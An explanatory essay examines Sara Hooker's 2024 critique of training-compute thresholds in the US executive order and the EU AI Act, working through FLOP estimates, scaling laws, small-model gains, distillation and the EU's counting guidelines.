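# Sara Hooker's 2024 critique of compute thresholds in AI governance

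## What is a compute threshold, and what did Hooker's paper claim?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places extra duties on an AI model or its developer. The computation is the arithmetic that computers perform while training the model. The United States adopted a threshold in an executive order of October 2023, and the European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024. In July 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, a long essay criticising both. She called thresholds in their current form "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (Hooker, 2024).

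### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that defends thresholds, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, chip speed would be the car's speed.

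Outsiders can rarely count the operations directly, but they can estimate them. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words that the model processes in training). The 6 has a simple origin. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the first. Two plus four is six.

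Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the US threshold was 10^26. Meta's model used nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold with a model of the same size.

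Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much compute a model will take, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data when planning it. This explains much of the appeal for lawmakers, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

### The two rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, in the text that the Federal Register (2023) printed, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks or by evading human control. Companies had to tell the government about

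- their training activities and plans, and the security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

These were duties to inform. Section 4.2 did not require a developer to obtain a licence or to hold back a model.

The order left it to the Secretary to define which models were covered and to update that definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that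 rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting rule in September 2024.

By contrast, the EU rule classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the current text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider may try to rebut this. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

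Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties concerning documentation and copyright. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. It must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The EU also counts more compute than the usual estimate, which covers only the main training run. Recital 111 includes the compute used for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run.

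This rule is in force. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that providers of the most advanced models must now address risks including loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but Article 51 still has 10^25 in the Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary law. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

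### Where the essay came from

Hooker submitted the first version on 8 July 2024 and a revision on 30 July. Cohere For AI was the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops and sells language models, so Hooker's employer had a commercial interest in how governments choose which developers to regulate. The essay's examples of small models that outperform much larger ones include two of Cohere's own, Command R, with 35 billion parameters, and Aya 23, with 8 billion. It is not obvious which kind of rule would have served Cohere's interest. A threshold of 10^26 exempts all but the largest developers, while a test based partly on measured performance, which Hooker prefers, might cover companies that train smaller models.

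The same month, the lab issued *The Limits of Thresholds* (Cohere, 2024), a primer for policymakers that is based on the essay but milder in tone. It concedes that setting a threshold above nearly all existing models is "sensible" if the goal is to address future risks, and that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit". Its summary says that existing models are unlikely to meet the current thresholds, but the body says that "few" do. "Few" is the better description, since *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both available before the primer appeared, above the EU threshold.

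In the acknowledgments, Hooker thanks 27 people for feedback and says she makes a habit of seeking out the strongest counterarguments, but she doesn't identify who disagreed with her. Two of the people she thanks, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, are co-founders of Cohere. Another is Lennart Heim, who two months before the essay had published the main defence of the policy, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), with Leonie Koessler. Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds "not sufficient" and describe them as one tool among many. Both sides therefore agreed that compute is an imperfect measure, but disagreed about whether it is good enough for the job lawmakers gave it.

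### Two questions and five conclusions

Hooker starts by arguing that a government must estimate how large a risk is and where it comes from, and agree on a proportionate response. Either step can go wrong. In the fourteenth century, people did not know that rats carried the plague, so they could not act on the cause. In 1666, the authorities in London knew the city could burn but hesitated to act when the fire broke out.

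Applied to AI, this gives the essay's two questions. Is compute, measured in FLOP, a meaningful measure of a model's risk? And is a hard-coded line an effective response to that risk? Hooker's answer to both is largely no, and the essay draws five conclusions:

1. The relationship between compute and risk is changing rapidly, because better data and techniques applied outside training make small models more capable.
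2. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so it is hard to tell whether any given threshold is in the right place.
3. Laws must specify how to count FLOP, or developers will find loopholes.
4. Governments should be open about which risks concern them and where they are putting their limited resources.
5. A fixed number is likely to fail when models change this quickly, so regulators should use a dynamic threshold, one that moves by rule, and should combine compute with other measures.

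Hooker objects to governments using a single static compute threshold on its own. She says FLOP could remain one component of a broader index of risk, provided that lawmakers define it properly.

### Did anyone justify the numbers?

Hooker complains that none of the policies includes a reason for its number, such as why a threshold should be 10^26 and not 10^27 or 3 × 10^25. Hooker argues that a threshold should ideally reflect a scientific consensus about the scale at which particular risks appear, and that governments should invite technical reports from a range of experts before adopting one. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can then leak. But these harms appear in models far below either threshold, so they cannot explain why the thresholds were set where they were. Hooker also suspects that the US threshold shaped the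 European one. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian had spoken of the "signaling power" of the values in the US order, and Hooker thinks they probably influenced the debate in Europe.

The complaint is a fair description of the US order. The order names the dangers fairly precisely but contains no argument connecting any of them to the 10^26 threshold. The best defense of that number is that it was provisional.

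The complaint is less fair to the EU. Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and sets 10^25 as an initial threshold, which Article 51 directs the Commission to adjust when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission had also published a rationale, quoted in Cohere's own primer, that models above the threshold could pose systemic risks because their capabilities "are not yet well enough understood". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the most advanced models may bring novel risks because they push the state of the art, and acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks too. This is a reason to put a threshold near the frontier, but not the kind Hooker wants, since it identifies no danger that begins at 10^25 and would have supported 2 × 10^25 equally well.

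Hooker also observes that no model then deployed met the US criteria, while the EU threshold would affect "only a handful". Defenders of thresholds accept the point about the US criteria. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise reports no known model above 10^26 FLOP, which it estimates is about five times the training compute of GPT-4. But the point holds only for the general-purpose threshold. Hooker reports that a protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the 10^23 threshold for biological models by a factor of six, apparently without being more dangerous than its predecessors. That case supports a different criticism, that the biological threshold was too low.

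Those who favour thresholds intend the category to contain no current models. They worry that the next generation of models will have dangerous abilities that current models lack, so they think a government needs a threshold that only the next generation will cross. The government can then ask for information before or soon after the new abilities appear. On this view, the threshold is an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, and a model can cross it without being dangerous. Hooker recognises this reasoning and calls the thresholds an example of "precautionary policy".

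A precaution needs more justification when it imposes a greater burden. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which cites Hooker's essay and accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, distinguishes two cases. If crossing a threshold restricted how a company could deploy a model, the government would need a careful cost-benefit analysis. If crossing it only means registering with the government, wrongly including a model creates some unnecessary paperwork. The US order was close to the second case. The EU Act requires providers above the threshold to evaluate their models and mitigate the risks, so the case for demanding a justified number is stronger there.

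Hooker replies that governments are short of technical staff and that models already in use cause harm through bias, disinformation and invented facts. A threshold that almost no current model meets diverts governments' limited attention from those harms. This objection is weaker because neither policy relied on thresholds alone. The EU Act separately regulates AI systems according to how people use them, whatever their training compute, as Cohere's primer acknowledges, and the US order gave tasks to more than fifty federal agencies.

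The precautionary answer also has a weakness, since it rests on the assumption that new dangers will appear first in the models with the most training compute. If a smaller model can acquire the same abilities, it will fall below the threshold and go unexamined, however carefully the government chose the number.

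## Does more training compute mean a more dangerous model?

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's main evidence that small models can catch up with large ones comes from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models by their average score on a set of tests. Hooker tracked the best score each day among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In about two years, the average of these daily bests doubled from 38.59% to 77.15%. Over the same period, more and more larger models scored worse than the best small one. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

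Hooker is challenging a belief that many AI researchers share. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that adding computation had consistently beaten attempts to build human knowledge into programs. Hooker grants that scale has been the most dependable way to improve a model, and says companies also like it because a bigger model is easier to plan for than a new idea. But Sutton's argument doesn't explain why Falcon did worse than smaller models.

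Hooker's explanation starts with data. Developers who remove duplicates from the training text, or prune its weaker parts, can get the same result with fewer tokens and therefore fewer operations. Hooker also points to techniques that add little or no training compute, which she groups under "optimisation". Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, train it on people's preferences, let it use tools or look things up, or have it write out its reasoning before it answers.

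Architecture, the design of the network, also matters because it determines how much performance a given amount of compute produces. Convolutional networks changed that amount for images, and transformers changed it for text. Hooker expects another such change because current networks learn inefficiently. They see every training example about equally often and learn the common patterns early, so a large model uses much of its extra size to learn rare ones. An architecture that learned rare patterns with less compute could make any existing threshold irrelevant. This is a prediction, whereas the gains from data and optimisation had already happened when Hooker wrote.

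However, the leaderboard evidence is flawed because it sorts models by parameters, while the laws set thresholds in operations. Token counts are public for Falcon, BLOOM and Llama-3 8B, so the 6 × N × D formula gives a rough estimate of the operations used to train each.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
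| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times the compute, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on over four times as much text. BLOOM was also much larger than Llama-3 8B but used about half the compute. So when a small model beats a large one, part of the reason may be that its developer used compute for longer training instead of a bigger network, and a law that counts FLOP would include that compute.

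Meta's Llama-3 8B, released seven months after Falcon, is a better model trained with a fifth of the compute. But neither law would have treated the two models differently, because both fall below both legal thresholds. Falcon used 38% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Llama-3 8B used 7%.

The doubling of the scores should also be discounted somewhat. The test questions were public, and Hugging Face replaced the tests in June 2024, partly because some models showed signs of having trained on them. Hooker also compares the best small model with every large model on the list, including the badly made ones. This proves that a large model can be poor, but not that the most capable models of the day were small, which is what would count against a threshold near the frontier.

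Performance is also not the same as danger. Hooker imagines two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which then receives safety training. That model presents a far lower risk, but the FLOP count doesn't reflect the difference.

### What scaling laws predict

To put a threshold at the point where danger begins, a government would need to know which abilities a given amount of compute will produce. Researchers do have "scaling laws" that relate compute to results, but the result they predict is a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token in text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens,

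L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers sometimes convert the loss into perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

A typical scaling law has the form

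L(C) ≈ L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Developers use such curves to plan expensive training runs from cheap experiments.

Hooker objects that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for loss. Governments worry about particular abilities, but scores on particular tasks often don't follow a smooth curve. Some stay near zero as models grow and then jump, which researchers call emergence.

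Steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a jump in how often a model completes the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. Multiple-choice tests pose a different problem, because the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers offered, which its loss on ordinary text does not measure.

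Hooker also criticizes the statistics behind scaling laws. Each data point is an entire trained model, so researchers often fit the curve to fewer than 100 points. Other researchers have had trouble replicating some results under slightly different assumptions, even for loss. Small errors also build up over the several orders of magnitude that a lawmaker's forecast must cover, whereas a developer only needs to forecast the next training run.

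The essay makes an exception for code generation, which has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. This complicates Hooker's general conclusion, because cyberattacks involve writing code and were one of the dangers named in the US order. For a government concerned mainly with cyberattacks, compute might be a better guide to risk than the essay implies. Still, writing programs that pass tests is a different skill from breaking into a network, and the curve doesn't show at what point a model that can do the first becomes able to do the second.

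### A filter or a verdict?

Hooker concludes that there is "limited scientific support" for using exact compute thresholds alone to sort models by risk. The policy's main defenders hardly dispute this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. In an August 2024 revision, they replied that Hooker's essay raises relevant challenges but "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for.

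Their own argument is that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, and a lower loss tends to come with greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. It will probably also have more users who depend on it more heavily, so any failure would do more harm.

Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages of using compute. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider could verify the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts small companies. They agree that capability tests are better proxies for risk, but these tests take a lot of time and require a finished model, so they are a poor way to decide which models to test.

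Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to determine which developers must notify the government and examine their models. The results would determine which safeguards each model needs. They would accept a law that required precautionary safeguards for any model above the threshold, if developers could drop those that proved unnecessary.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the same two-stage system in October 2024, a month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned compute thresholds while vetoing an AI safety bill. The article makes the precautionary argument concrete with a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below its successor's. Developers would test every model above the threshold for abilities such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If the tests found nothing alarming, the government would raise the threshold for the next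 generation. Without some threshold, the article argues, every startup would have to run expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger.

Hooker's point about scaling laws does not defeat the proposal to use a compute threshold to select models for testing. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, nobody can say that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, and a law that banned models above that number would be arbitrary. But the same ignorance is a reason to test models larger than any that came before. Hooker's example of two models, one with safety training and one without, doesn't defeat the proposal either. It shows that a FLOP count can't establish whether a model is dangerous, but the proposal relies on tests for that. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites Hooker's essay in conceding that thresholds are "imprecise", but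 still recommends them for pre-selecting models.

The evidence about small models is a more serious problem for compute thresholds, but which use of a threshold it undermines depends on whether small models gain a dangerous ability before or after large ones. Suppose the ability first appears in a very large model. The threshold catches that model, the developer tests it, and the government learns of the danger. Two years later, better techniques let another company build the same ability into a model below the threshold. The threshold helped detect the ability when it first appeared, but it can't track the ability's spread to smaller models. Transformer acknowledges that this is a "tricky debate" and leaves it aside. Hooker's leaderboard examples all concern this later spread, with small models matching what larger ones could already do.

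The important claim for early warning is therefore the article's statement that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". Hooker's essay does not refute it. If it stopped being true, a new ability could first appear in a model below the threshold, and the filter would fail to give the warning its defenders designed it to give. Transformer saw a possible sign of this in o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by reasoning at length before giving them. The publication suggested that a law could also count other kinds of compute, or cover any model whose abilities matched those of models above the threshold.

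### What the developers disclosed in 2026

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, which made the claim about frontier models hard to check. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figure includes the training that follows the main run, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

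These numbers are low by the standards of 2024. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Three years of growth at that rate would give about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but some of the leading models of 2026 used less than a tenth of that.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed the reasons on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 paper that made scaling laws for language models famous, so neither is a natural sceptic about scale. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capability, and that total training compute had become a much worse guide than loss to a model's ability. Kaplan thought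 a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one model. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but said that much of it goes on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success).

This is the strongest evidence so far for Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and capability was changing quickly. Unlike the leaderboard scores, it is directly relevant to early warning.

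The disclosure is limited to "most" models, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If they did, a threshold of 10^26 would have caught the most capable Claude models of the year while missing other strong ones. The disclosure also covers only one company, which believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do.

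In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

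Under a scaling law with fixed techniques, we would expect the opposite, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Better algorithms could explain the break in the trend, but so could more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training runs for two years, and then resumed scaling just as two years of accumulated research came into use. On that reading, compute still mattered a great deal. The loss figures alone aren't enough to separate the two causes, and they may also contain some measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that the company had changed how it divides text into tokens.

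The same data support Hooker's point about scaling laws more clearly. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan explains that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what the model gains at that stage.

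So a regulator could not have used even an accurate forecast of loss to determine which of these models was the most capable, let alone what each could do. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its curve, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Hooker had made much the same complaint about compute two years earlier.

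The most direct legal consequence is that the 10^26 FLOP threshold is no longer a dependable early warning if models that advance the frontier can fall below it. McCandlish's disclosure is much weaker evidence against the 10^25 threshold, which the EU uses and Anthropic now recommends. A model that used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP might have used 4 × 10^25, which is well above the lower threshold, or 9 × 10^24, which is just below it.

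Better algorithms will gradually make the lower threshold less useful too, at a rate that depends on how fast they improve. If, for illustration, new techniques cut the compute needed for a given ability each year to a third of the previous year's level, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years.

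## Can training compute be measured well enough for law, and what did Hooker recommend instead?

Even if every FLOP added the same amount of capability, a law would still need a rule for which ones to count. Hooker argues that neither the US order nor the EU Act supplied a clear one. A regulator can settle her objections about arithmetic, such as whether integer operations count, by writing a definition. But a better definition of training compute won't resolve her objections about work that improves a model outside training.

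### Work outside the training run

A developer can improve a model's answers by running more computation each time someone uses it, which Hooker calls inference-time compute. For example, the developer might have the model produce 100 answers for a second program to choose from, or add a retrieval system that puts relevant documents in the prompt. Some models can accept whole books in one prompt, so a user could supply sensitive biological data that wasn't in the training data. None of this adds to training compute, apart from a little fine-tuning in some cases.

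Hooker writes that such techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times a model's base performance. But in the source she cites, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured the gains in equivalent training compute, not performance. For a technique that raises the score of a model trained with compute C, they estimated C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score, and called C′/C the compute-equivalent gain.

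A gain of 5 therefore means that a model does as well as one trained with five times the compute, which is much less than doing five times as well. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, for example, five times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by only about 8%. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold would. This required no extra training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce.

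Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and have little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow. Giving a model a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, while more training tends to improve performance on all tasks. Still, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and given an improvement equivalent to ten times as much training compute would match a 9 × 10^25 FLOP model on some tasks while remaining below the EU threshold.

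In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the improvement usually levels off, though it continues for longer in mathematics and coding. They suggest that regulators convert the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the training total. But the same model can use different amounts of compute to reason for different users, so a regulator would have to choose which amount to count.

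Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that expensive answers are bad for business, which should discourage evasion. That is true for a company with millions of users, but cost is less likely to deter a person who wants one dangerous answer, because they may be able to afford a single request even at a thousand times the usual price.

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student's compute count omits the compute used to train the teacher. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at about tenfold in one case. Pistillo and Villalobos also use a saving of up to tenfold, partly because some distilled models are about ten times smaller than their teachers, but that size difference doesn't show that the students are equally capable. When they compare distilled and ordinary models with the same performance, the best distilled ones use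 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

### Deciding what to count

Defenders of thresholds agreed that the measure needed work, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* acknowledges that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The European Commission published a fairly detailed one for the EU in July 2025, a year after Hooker's essay, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

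| Compute spent on | Counts towards the EU's 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the provider's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer builds into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
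| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Testing the model | No |

Mixture-of-experts models create the largest ambiguity Hooker identified. They divide part of the network into many "experts" and send each token to only a few of them, so a compute count could cover all the experts or only the active ones. Hooker recommends counting them all, since the model's performance depends on all of them.

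Take an invented model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives two very different answers:

- by active parameters, 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP;
- by total parameters, 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first figure is less than a third of the EU threshold, and the second is nine times it. Only the first approximates the operations the computers performed. The run trains every expert, but each expert processes only its own share of the tokens, while the second figure assumes that every parameter processes every token.

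Counting the operations actually performed therefore resolves most of this objection, and the European Commission takes this approach. Under its guidelines, developers may multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and the six-operation shortcut is offered only for some dense models. Alternatively, developers can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 10,000 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that speed, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would take about a week. The larger figure would take seven months, so a regulator with access to the hardware records could easily tell them apart.

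The operation count still can't show whether a mixture-of-experts model is more capable than a dense model trained with the same number of operations. This is a problem with compute as a proxy, and Hooker's recommendation wouldn't solve it either, because a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is not equivalent to a trillion-parameter dense model.

Chips can also use less precise numbers to save time and memory. The US order counted integer and floating-point operations alike, which Hooker says makes no sense because lower precision usually harms performance. She also warns that the EU Act, which mentions only floating-point operations, might ignore integer ones, creating a loophole. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point operations count the same. It is less clear whether integer operations count, since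 the Act itself refers to floating-point operations.

Hooker asks whether the compute count for a combined model should cover only the final model or everything that went into it. If a developer averages or merges the weights of several models, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them.

Developers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. An error of this size matters for few models. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the exact method is not critical when training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, 30% is about ten weeks' growth.

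### When several developers train one model

Developers often publish models that others train further, and Hooker doubts that anyone can keep an accurate total of the compute everyone used. The European Commission treats further work by the original provider as part of the same model. Another company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. When the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new provider's version has it too.

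Pistillo and Villalobos, writing before the guidelines, had proposed a 15% threshold for the US rule. They took a 2% reduction in a model's loss as the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from noise, and under a published scaling law that reduction takes 14.4% more compute. They would ignore fine-tuning below that threshold so that people making small adjustments to open models would not have to report them.

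Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning from the count. They wrote in 2024 that it usually added only about 1% to the compute used in the main training run, and that developers repeat it many times for the same model. They suggest that regulators build a safety buffer of about a factor of ten into the threshold to allow for later improvements. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of training compute, so the 1% figure is out of date and a count limited to the main run could miss a good deal.

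The Commission's one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a company takes another provider's model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it with 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the addition is only 31% of the original. The original model is below the threshold, and the company that modified it doesn't normally count as a provider. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about this one.

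### The biological threshold

The US order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological data was easier to cross and easier to avoid. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it six-fold, and many other models were within a factor of ten of it, according to a 2024 analysis by Maug and colleagues that Hooker cites. Hooker's impression is that these models don't clearly present more risk than earlier ones, but she doesn't base this on a safety test. A threshold can also be a useful filter even if some of the models it selects are harmless.

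The loophole is more damaging. Hooker reports that a developer could avoid the lower biological threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set. For example, the developer of a protein model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations could add slightly more ordinary text than protein data. This would roughly double the compute to 6 × 10^23, six times the biological threshold, but the general threshold of 10^26 would now apply, and the model would be more than 160 times below it. Hooker names two existing models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences although their developers did not train them mainly on such data.

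Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Researchers have less evidence of scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and data quality matters more. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers.

### Gaps that remain

Distillation is the clearest gap in the EU's count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the operations a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the operations used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens for a student model, at two operations per parameter per token, would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If training the student took another 3 × 10^24, the student's counted total would be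 3.4 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold.

If the teacher is also sold in the EU, its provider already has duties for it, though not for the student. Pistillo and Villalobos raise the possibility that a developer might instead keep the teacher private and sell only the student. The Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, including use in processes essential to providing a product, but its examples don't include training a student.

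Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to cover distilled models. A law could cover any student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold, but this would include tiny models that can do very little. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP, compared with fewer than 20 above 10^25, so the extra work for regulators would have been manageable. They propose a similar reduction in the threshold when developers enlarge an already trained model, which takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch.

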